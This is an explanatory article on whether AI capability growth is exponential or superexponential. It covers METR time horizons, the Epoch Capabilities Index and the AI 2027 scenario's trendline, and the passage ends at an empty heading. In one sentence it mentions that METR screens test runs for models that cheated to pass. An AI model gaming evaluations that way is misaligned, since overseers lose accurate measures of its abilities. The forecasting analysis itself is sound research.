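# Is AI Progress Superexponential? Fitting Capability Trends and Judging Models Against the AI 2027 Trendline

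## The question, the time horizon and the AI 2027 scenario

Researchers who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often plot a measure of the best systems' capabilities against their release dates, then extend the curve. Most agree that it rises steeply, but they disagree about its shape. Growth is exponential if capability doubles at regular intervals, and superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. A third view is that AI progress recently switched from one steady exponential rate to a faster one. The shape affects forecast dates because superexponential growth can reach the level of the best human experts years before exponential growth does.

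Major releases tend to reopen the argument, since a new model lands above or below some line that a forecaster drew in advance. The best-known of these lines comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI overtakes humans during 2027. In November 2026, opinion was sharply split on how the scenario was faring. Several of its authors (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. Eleven days afterwards, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scenario overstated by more than a hundredfold the length of the tasks that AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI and Google. Understanding why they disagreed so widely about the same year requires knowing what each was measuring.

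### From task results to a time horizon

The usual measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses human working time as a common unit because scores on different benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems on which developers score their models, are hard to compare. Models also master new benchmarks so fast that no single one covers the range from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025.

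METR first assembles tasks that a program can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues used 170. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took nine minutes. Writing custom code for graphics chips to speed up a tool that tests trading strategies took eight hours.

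METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate. The model then attempts the same tasks, using software that lets it run commands and see the results over many steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its current measurements, describes six independent runs per task, followed by a check for runs in which the model cheated to pass. Each run counts as a success or a failure.

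The last step is a curve. Success gets rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from near 100% to near 0%, to the relation between success and the logarithm of human time:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the time a human takes to complete the task. Two parameters, β and h, are fitted for each model. The parameter β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve predicts an 80% chance of success.

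Suppose an invented model attempts five tasks six times each:

| Human time for the task | Successes in six runs | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 | 83% | 82% |
| 30 minutes | 4 | 67% | 68% |
| 1 hour | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 2 | 33% | 32% |
| 4 hours | 1 | 17% | 18% |

The model's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is about 17 minutes, because the fitted curve crosses those success rates at those task lengths. No task in the set was 17 minutes long, and the model once finished a four-hour task. The gap between the horizons depends on β. If success fell more gradually as tasks got longer, the 80% horizon would be further below the 50% horizon. Among real models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Comparing one model's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon would therefore typically introduce an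 error of at least two doublings.

On this measure, GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures a forum user posted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) used 4 hours 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as its example. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. By then, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which drew on reporting by The Information.

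### What a time horizon leaves out

A two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model can also complete some tasks longer than its horizon, as the invented model above did when its longest success was four times its 50% horizon. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, opens its summary *METR Time Horizons* by describing the horizon roughly as the longest task a model can manage, before giving the correct method.

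A model's chance of success can also differ widely between tasks as long as its 50% horizon. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. So the curve partly reflects variation among tasks that take people equally long, and partly a model's inconsistency from one attempt to the next.

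The time horizon is a poor guide to how much of a job AI can do. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and the people it times are new to them. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes a new contractor two hours, and someone who knows the project may need far less time. In one test on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix an issue as the people who maintained the code. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

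Another gap is work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November 2026 update, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. The best recent models had still improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in METR's grading, but nobody has yet fitted a trend line to this progress. Naam's complaint about the famous charts rests on this difference between tidy tasks and ordinary work.

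### Doublings and logarithmic scales

The time horizon rose about four thousandfold, from two seconds to 2 hours 17 minutes. On an ordinary chart, all but the last few models would lie flat along the bottom. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling takes up the same space, whether from one minute to two or from one day to two. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time and makes a straight line. Superexponential growth has a shrinking doubling time, so its line bends upward. A break in trend, where growth changes from one constant rate to another, makes two straight lines that meet at a corner.

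The table compares the three shapes using invented numbers. In all three, the time horizon starts at one hour and takes six months to double for the first time. In the second column, the doubling time stays at six months. In the third column, it drops to four months after the second doubling and stays there. In the last column, each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before.

| Horizon | Exponential | Break in trend | Superexponential |
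|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | month 0 | month 0 | month 0 |
| 2 hours | month 6 | month 6 | month 6 |
| 4 hours | month 12 | month 12 | month 10.8 |
| 8 hours | month 18 | month 16 | month 14.6 |
| 16 hours | month 24 | month 20 | month 17.7 |
| 32 hours | month 30 | month 24 | month 20.2 |
| 64 hours | month 36 | month 28 | month 22.1 |

After three doublings the curves are less than four months apart, which is not much when labs release models every few months. After six doublings the fastest is more than a year ahead of the slowest.

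Measured doubling times have shortened. Kwa and colleagues put the average from 2019 to early 2025 at 207 days, about seven months, and thought the pace might have picked up in 2024. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave about 210 days for the historical trend, 185 for 2024 and 135 for 2025 up to that point. Faisal's article gives 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for the updated chart of November 2026. A superexponential would produce a falling series like this, but so would a break in trend if the averaging periods straddled the break.

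Whether a trend line is straight also depends on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring the time horizons of very capable models requires very long tasks, which are expensive to build and to time. Many forecasters therefore also use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale because any one benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners must compare students who took different tests. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fits them all together so that the expected score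 is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))). A model is expected to score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4, so a model at 140 should score about 25% on it and a model at 150 about 72%. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The zero point and unit size are therefore arbitrary, and only differences between scores are meaningful.

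This formula has the same form as METR's, with C in place of the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line in ECI roughly corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon. At that ratio, an index rising by a steady 15 points a year means three doublings a year, or one every four months, and an index whose yearly gain keeps growing means superexponential growth in horizons. However, the ratio was observed in only one period, and the method doesn't guarantee that it will stay constant. If a doubling came to correspond to fewer points, horizons could grow superexponentially while the index kept rising in a straight line.

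### The AI 2027 scenario

Kokotajlo and colleagues published the AI 2027 scenario on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 over concerns that the company was acting recklessly, according to a column in The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record in competitions; Thomas Larsen, founder of the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it readable.

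The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that focuses its models on AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 lets it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027. Agent-3 follows in March. It is a "superhuman coder" that does any programming task as well as the company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. By the end of the year, AI surpasses all humans at all tasks. The story then splits into two endings: in one the race continues, and in the other the developers slow down.

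The *AI 2027* team thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI of this kind, but their median dates were somewhat later. *AI 2027* also allows that the events of 2027 might run up to about five times slower or faster. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail permitted, and that its overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

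The trendline that people now compare models with comes from a chart in a side box to AI 2027's March 2027 chapter. The chart shows 80% time horizons on coding tasks, and its line bends upward on a logarithmic scale. AI 2027 starts from METR's doubling times, seven months up to 2024 and four months since, and assumes the trend keeps speeding up. On that assumption, by March 2027 AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, and succeed 80% of the time. The authors replaced the curve in December 2025 after finding a mistake in how they had generated the original.

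AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* gives the group's main reason for expecting the time-horizon trend to bend upward. It argues that people handle long projects with general skills such as planning, organising and learning as they go, and that these skills let them take on projects of almost any length. An AI should therefore need fewer new skills to get from one year to a hundred thousand years than from one second to one day. The post adds that AI may begin to speed up its own development, but acknowledges that diminishing returns work against an upward bend.

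When GPT-5's 80% horizon was measured at 25 minutes, a commenter under tdo's post noted that the curve predicted four hours by the end of 2025 and called the result strong evidence against it. Seven months later, progress looked faster than expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that the 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. Taken at face value, these estimates imply a doubling time of about two months. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end would be almost no improvement over the earlier model.

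Both verdicts from November 2026 rest on other kinds of evidence. Lifland and colleagues compared AI-attributable acceleration, the part of a speedup in AI progress that comes from AI doing AI research. They started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that estimate with a range of 1.3 to 3 times and a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. Lifland and colleagues attributed most of the speedup to AI, which gave them a factor of 1.7, and looked up that factor in the scenario's timeline. Naam compared 80% horizons, but took them from work inside two companies instead of from METR's task suite. Because these measures differ, a model could be behind the scenario's chart of coding horizons while its developer's research was ahead of the scenario's timeline.

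## How exponential and superexponential growth differ

Forecasters who study a chart before choosing a curve can nearly always find one that fits. Writing down the candidate curves first guards against this, because each implies a different pace for future doublings. The word "superexponential" is too vague to identify a curve. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal pointed out that infinitely many curves grow faster than an exponential, and that anyone who argues for one has to say which.

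The table lists six candidates. In them, t is the time since the forecast began, H₀ is the time horizon at t = 0, and the other letters are constants the forecaster must estimate.

| Curve | Time horizon at time t | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | H₀ · 2^(t/T) | Always T |
| Break in trend | H₀ · 2^(t/T₁) until time d, then multiplied by 2 every T₂ | T₁, then T₂ |
| Shrinking doublings | H₀ / (1 − st/T)^m | Falls by a fraction s with each doubling |
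| Hyperbolic | H₀ / (1 − t/t*) | Halves with each doubling |
| Double exponential | H₀ · 2^(a(e^(gt) − 1)) | Keeps falling, but by a smaller fraction each time |
| Logistic | K / (1 + e^(−r(t − c))) | Nearly constant at first, then lengthens until doublings stop |

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that most of these curves follow from an assumption about feedback, or how the speed of progress depends on the capability A that AI has already reached. If speed is proportional to A, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to A raised to a power above one, growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity on a definite date. An intermediate case, where speed is proportional to A times its logarithm, gives a double exponential, which grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. If a term that starts tiny and grows with the square of A is subtracted from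 the speed in the exponential case, growth follows a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling K.

A shorter doubling time doesn't by itself make growth superexponential. METR (2026) lowered its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89 after revising its task set, but each figure describes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In September 2025, AXRP asked METR's David Rein whether progress was going superexponential. Rein guessed, with low confidence, that AI had moved to a four-month doubling time and that growth was "still just exponential". Rein also called it "pretty sketchy" to fit lines with corners to 10 or 15 data points.

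### Deriving the shrinking-doubling curve

If the first doubling takes a time T and each later one is shorter by a fraction s, the second takes T(1 − s), the third T(1 − s)², and so on. These times form a geometric series, and the first n of them add up to

T(1 − (1 − s)^n) / s

As n grows, (1 − s)^n shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings take a total of only T/s. With T = 4 months and s = 10%, the doublings take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on, and the curve reaches infinity after 40 months.

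To find the horizon on a given date, set the sum equal to t and solve for the number of doublings:

n = ln(1 − st/T) / ln(1 − s)

The horizon is then H₀ · 2^n, which is the formula in the table with m = −ln 2 / ln(1 − s), or about 6.6 when s is 10%. When s is 50%, m equals one and the curve is the simple hyperbola. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AIs taking over the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed would double the AIs' speed and so halve the wait for the next doubling. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, and computer speed would reach infinity at four years.

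The next table starts both curves at one hour.

| Months elapsed | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 hours | 10.4 hours | 1.3 |
| 24 | 64 hours | 415 hours | 6.5 |
| 36 | 512 hours | 3.8 million hours | 7,400 |
| 40 | 1,024 hours | infinite | |

After a year the superexponential is only 1.3 times higher than the plain exponential. By comparison, the top of METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than 12 times the bottom. After two years the superexponential is 6.5 times higher, but only if the plain exponential's doubling time was fixed in advance. An exponential with a doubling time of 2.8 months, chosen afterwards, could stay within a factor of two of the superexponential for the whole two years. By the third year the two curves would be distinguishable whatever doubling time was chosen, but the superexponential would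 by then have passed a thousand years of full-time work.

Two superexponentials can be just as hard to tell apart. titotal fitted METR's data with a shrinking-doubling curve and with another three-parameter curve that also bends upward, and found a negligible difference in fit. One went to infinity by 2030, while the other predicted a horizon of a few months for that year. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on how its doubling times shrink. If they run 40/10 months, 40/11, 40/12 and so on, roughly as in a double exponential, the first few are 4, 3.6 and 3.3 months. These are almost the same as in the worked example, and after ten doublings the two curves are less than three months apart. But this series has no finite sum, so its curve never reaches infinity. At month 40, when the other curve is infinite, this one has completed about 16 doublings.

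The divergence date T/s also doesn't depend on H₀. titotal objected that a forecaster could start from a horizon of one nanosecond and still get an infinite horizon on the same date. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, answers that forecasters shouldn't change the starting horizon alone. It argues that the ease of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so a model with a much shorter horizon should have a longer doubling time, which shifts the whole curve to the right. This resolves the objection, but the date still depends heavily on the estimates of T and s, and a forecaster who measures the current horizon perfectly will get the date wrong if s is wrong.

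### The infinite-horizon argument

One argument for superexponential growth follows almost directly from the definition of a time horizon. Kwa and colleagues consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can complete every task human experts can, with a success rate of at least, say, 80%. Its success rate stays at or above 80% at every task length, so its 80% horizon is infinite. An exponential is finite on every date, so if such a system ever arrives, the horizon must have grown faster than exponentially at some point before then.

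A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that any AI is a finite system, so its horizon might reach 10,000 years but could never be infinite. Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what a horizon measures. An infinite horizon makes little sense if the horizon measures a task's difficulty, such as its number of steps, because harder tasks always exist. But METR's horizon measures performance relative to people, so an AI's horizon would be infinite if it could do whatever people can do.

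Even on the human-relative reading, the horizon might stay finite. The AI Futures Project describes three ways the success rate of a vastly superhuman AI could vary with task length. It could rise as tasks get longer, fall but level off above 80%, or drop below 80% only for extremely long tasks. In the third case, the 80% horizon would be enormous but finite. The group thinks this case is the least likely but doesn't rule it out. METR's logistic curve can't represent the first two cases, because it always falls toward zero as tasks get longer.

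A thought experiment supports the group's view. Human programmers sped up a hundredfold could make 100 independent attempts in the time allowed for one. If they can recognise a correct solution, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, their chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^100, which exceeds 80% once p is about 2%. Speed alone could therefore raise their success rate above 80% at any task length, provided p stays at about 2% or higher. But long projects rarely offer independent attempts and an easy way to recognise success. The group also requires an AI to finish as quickly as a person and within a limited computing budget, and METR's definition includes neither condition.

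An AI with an infinite METR horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test set, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job. Ord compares the horizon with the average time a machine runs between failures, which goes to infinity when reliability reaches 100%, even though everything else about the machine can stay finite.

The weakness of the argument is that it leaves the timing of the bend open. Horizons could double every four months until they reached several months of work, then jump to infinity when AI acquired its last missing skills. The AI Futures Project accepts that growth might stay close to exponential until near the end, but considers an earlier, gradual bend more likely. A bend that came after AI could do month-long projects would not affect forecasts that AI will transform research at that point.

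### Whether longer tasks get easier to add

An earlier bend needs a different argument, such as the AI Futures Project's point about general skills like planning. In its reply to titotal, the group argues that a person doing a long project splits it into parts, attempts one, and then either moves on or revises the plan. The person uses the same few skills repeatedly, whereas short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, which AI has to acquire piece by piece. An improvement in planning or in noticing mistakes should therefore help with all long tasks at once.

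There are signs of this in software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes AI agents that keep testing and revising their work on well-specified programming projects, so they can usually recover from a bad decision. If agents can repair most of their errors, the chance of failure no longer grows with every extra hour of work. The post's author believes that 50% horizons are already well into superexponential growth. The argument applies mainly to tasks with clear tests. On other work, the post notes, poor judgment and unrecognised mistakes still hold AI back.

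titotal doubts that the difficulty of doubling falls with length, for AI especially. The internet is full of tutorials and worked examples for short tasks, but has few for projects that last a year. An amateur can often get through a week's job by following instructions and copying code, while a year-long project usually needs someone with years of experience. Since today's models learn from huge numbers of examples, long projects might get harder for them to add, not easier.

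Neither side has measured this. Eli Lifland, who wrote this part of the AI Futures Project's reply, tried to quantify the intuition by comparing the difficulty of fourfold jumps in horizon. Comparing the jump from one hour to four with the jump from one week to four weeks implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last. Comparing the one-to-four-week jump with the jump from one year to four years implied about 30%. Lifland expected substantial superexponential growth to begin somewhere between horizons of weeks and months. If those estimates are right, a curve with constant s bends too much at short horizons and too little at long ones, and an almost straight line up to horizons of about a week would be weak evidence against a later bend.

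### AI that speeds up AI research

Feedback from AI research could make growth superexponential regardless of the skills involved. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues thought that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research and development once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the time needed to reach month-long horizons. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week, so frontier models have now reached that range.

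Whether such feedback would keep shrinking the doubling time depends on how long AI takes to build a better successor, which Ord calls the generation time. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, improving how a company trains its next model takes months, and replacing today's chip-making machines takes decades. Ord proves that capability can reach infinity on a finite date only if the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough. If some steps always take a minimum amount of time, growth can still be superexponential, but capability never reaches infinity.

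Ord considers a minimum of this kind particularly likely, and describes the path that might result. Progress starts on an exponential set by the pace of human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the loop gets shorter and growth becomes superexponential. Once the loop can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and eventually it flattens as AI approaches some ceiling. On a long timescale, the middle of this path looks like a gradual break in trend, from one exponential to a faster one. A forecaster who fitted shrinking doubling times to that transition could do well for a while and then overshoot badly.

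The skills argument and the research argument lead to different predictions for the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AI Futures Project expects METR's horizons to bend upward because they are defined relative to people, but it doesn't expect every measure to bend. Its best guess is that the index will rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The index could still bend upward over time if AI research makes effective compute grow faster. So if horizons bend upward while the index rises steadily, further increases in task length are probably getting easier to achieve. If both bend, faster research is a better explanation, though a surge in spending on computing power could have the same effect.

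### Reasons to expect a slowdown

For progress to speed up, feedback has to outweigh the limits on inputs such as compute and money. Kwa and colleagues note that the compute used to train the most impressive language models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and early 2025. They were unsure whether companies could increase it by many more factors of ten within five years, and expected compute limits to slow the growth of horizons somewhat, with better algorithms partly offsetting the slowdown. Rein said on AXRP that the trend might simply reflect exponential growth in money and compute, and that the economy can't fund ever larger data centres indefinitely.

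Recent gains may also come from a one-time scale-up of reinforcement learning, which trains a model to work through many steps by rewarding it for completing tasks. Companies have relied on it heavily since 2024. Kwa and colleagues thought this would probably raise the growth rate, but warned that the easiest gains might run out. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow during 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and companies could no longer scale it up so cheaply. Even if growth then slowed, two years of 3.5-month doublings would leave horizons about ten times as long as seven-month doublings would have. METR's chart of November 2026 shows a doubling time of 3.6 months, so growth had not returned to the seven-month pace by then.

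A lasting change in the growth rate would shift forecasts much more than an error in measuring today's models. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At a doubling time of 218 days, AI would reach a one-month horizon about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the measured horizon would delay that by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

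Part of an apparent speedup can also come from shorter release delays, because METR dates models by their release. *AI 2027* had argued that companies were taking less time to release a finished model, and counted this in favour of a superexponential. titotal showed that it counts against one. If older models waited seven months for release and newer ones wait one, the models were finished further apart than their release dates suggest, so progress was slower than it looks. Lifland agreed to withdraw the argument.

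The most pessimistic candidate is the logistic curve, an S-curve that takes off and then flattens. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) explains how a series of S-curves could look exponential. It treats a model's horizon as the product of its base ability and its reasoning ability, each of which follows an S-curve. Reasoning ability took off just as base ability was levelling off, so the horizon kept rising. On this account, growth stays exponential only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving.

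The early part of an S-curve contains very little information about where its ceiling is. The simplest fit by Ge and colleagues, a single logistic curve, put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at that point, and the best models then had horizons of about two hours, so the fit implied a ceiling of about four hours. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours. A plateau at some higher level is still possible, and Ge and colleagues presented the fit to show how fragile such forecasts are, not as their own forecast. titotal had the same problem with RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, where a logistic fit indicated that AI was already close to the maximum score, which titotal didn't believe either.

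### Why METR did not forecast from a superexponential

METR included the infinite-horizon argument in its paper but based its forecasts on exponentials. It considered a superexponential forecast too speculative for an academic paper, because the result would depend heavily on prior beliefs about whether each doubling takes 10% or 20% less time than the last.

In the worked example, that choice moves the date of the infinite horizon by 20 months. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite at month 40 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and at month 20 if each takes 20% less. After a year, the steeper curve is only about 1.6 times higher than the other. A single model's error bars could cover that difference, yet a forecaster would have to rely on it to choose between the two dates.

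METR also reached early dates without a superexponential. Kwa and colleagues' long-run trend gave mid-2029 as the central estimate for a one-month horizon at 50% success, and the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 made 2027 plausible. They felt that these two exponentials already covered most of their uncertainty. That was reasonable for a one-month horizon, because exponential and superexponential curves have only begun to separate by then. Forecasts of when AI could do tasks that take people years depend almost entirely on s, so using only exponentials would be a poor choice there.

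## Choosing a measure and knowing its error

Whether a trend bends upward also depends on what the vertical axis measures. Charts of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) show AI improving at a fairly steady rate, while charts of time horizons on a linear scale show it curving sharply upward. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that these are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability itself, so "exponential" describes the measure as much as the AI.

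### Whether capability has equal units

To say that progress has sped up, a forecaster needs a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement. On the Celsius scale, for example, going from 10 to 20 degrees is as large a change as going from 20 to 30. Exam marks don't have this property. Someone who answers six questions out of ten is probably better at mathematics than someone who answers four, but not 50% better. Lewis thinks AI benchmarks are like exams because they usually rank models correctly, but the gaps between scores have no fixed meaning.

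The ECI has this problem despite its more complex mathematics. Epoch AI converts benchmark scores into capability with a logistic curve, and the choice of curve determines how much capability each gain in score represents. On a benchmark with a slope of one, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Lewis points out that a clipped straight line fits the benchmark data about as well but would space the models differently. The choice of curve affects the gaps between individual models more than the overall trend. A more serious problem is that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, so the measure changes along with the AI.

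Time horizons have a natural zero and a familiar unit, but using them as a direct measure of capability gives strange results. METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than twice its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. If horizon equaled capability, that one version update would have added more capability than the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Measured by 80% horizons, it would have added about 40% as much as everything before it.

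A logarithmic scale removes the oddity, and Lewis suggests why it might be the right scale. In studies of human test-takers, the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, and less able people take longer by a roughly constant multiple. If this is right, an AI whose ability rose in equal steps would have an exponentially growing time horizon, because people take exponentially longer on harder tasks.

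METR's data are compatible with this reading. Lewis found that each doubling of a model's horizon adds about six percentage points to the share of METR's tasks it completes. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) had already recovered METR's trend from each model's total score and a fixed steepness for the success curve, without data on which tasks the model solved.

Lewis's argument doesn't affect claims about the horizon itself. A forecaster can extrapolate horizons to predict whether AI will complete month-long software tasks half the time by a certain date, even if horizons aren't proportional to capability. But the argument does undermine inferences from the horizon to capability in general, because a superexponential horizon could correspond to steady progress on another scale that fits the same results.

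Both the ECI and METR's time horizons sped up in 2024. Agreement between unrelated measures would normally suggest that the speedup isn't an artifact of any one of them, but Lewis suspects a shared distortion, since companies began releasing models trained to reason step by step at about the time that benchmark designers began writing tests of multi-step reasoning. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones, so the same improvement could produce a larger jump in scores. METR's suite similarly combines a set of tasks that take a few seconds with a set of longer ones, and scores start rising faster at about the point where models finish the short set.

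Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and an early check by METR counts somewhat against it. The first version of the horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), repeated the analysis without the shortest tasks. In that version of the analysis, the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for 2019 to 2025, so the join had probably not distorted the average pace much by then. Still, the ECI and the time horizon are not fully independent measures, so a bend in both is weaker evidence than it would be if they were.

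Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad alternative, because what customers pay for a better model matters in its own right. But these indicators track capability only loosely. While time horizons rose from about one hour to five hours during 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software developers first found a 20% loss of productivity and later, with many caveats, a 20% gain.

### How difficulty rises with task length

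METR's formula contains a more specific assumption about the axis, which is that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested it in October 2026 on METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function f of it:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α − βf(log t))))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is the AI's ability, and β is a steepness that all the AIs share. If f is a straight line, this is METR's formula with a common slope. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, that could flatten or steepen but never fall.

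Their fuller version uses item-response theory, the educational testing method behind the ECI. It estimates each task's difficulty separately, based on which AIs solved it, so a task can be harder or easier than others of the same length. It also allows for an AI's repeated runs on the same task tending to have the same result. If those runs were independent, about 60% of the sets should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

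To check whether the extra flexibility helped, Nguyen and Fithian fitted the curves to four fifths of the task families at a time and used them to predict results on the rest. Both new versions beat the straight line on all 12 accuracy scores. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest AIs the fits were almost the same.

The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that interval were about equally hard for AI regardless of how long they took people. This is why going from 3 minutes to 30 was so much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

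A flat stretch in the curve of difficulty against task length can create an apparent acceleration. Suppose an AI's ability rises steadily, doubling its horizon every four months where the curve is straight. If difficulty rises only a quarter as fast between 2 and 30 minutes, the AI will cross that range, almost four doublings, in about four months instead of sixteen. Its horizon growth will speed up and then slow down, even though its ability rises at the same rate throughout. Frontier models crossed the real flat stretch between GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, so an artificial surge would fall in 2023 and 2024.

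This distortion mostly doesn't affect METR's published horizons, because METR fits a straight line through tasks of every length. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores to match METR's chart, the two were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). METR's numbers may therefore be closer to a general ability score, expressed in minutes, than to the task length at which an AI actually succeeds half the time. So the flat stretch can't explain a bend in METR's chart. It also can't explain faster growth since 2025, when frontier horizons were already above 30 minutes.

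Nguyen and Fithian warn that nobody knows how difficulty rises with task length beyond about 30 hours, where METR's 228 tasks end. Another stretch where difficulty barely rises would look like superexponential growth, and a stretch where it rises steeply could hide such growth. They did not challenge the exponential trend, and their method does not use release dates.

### Which success rate to use

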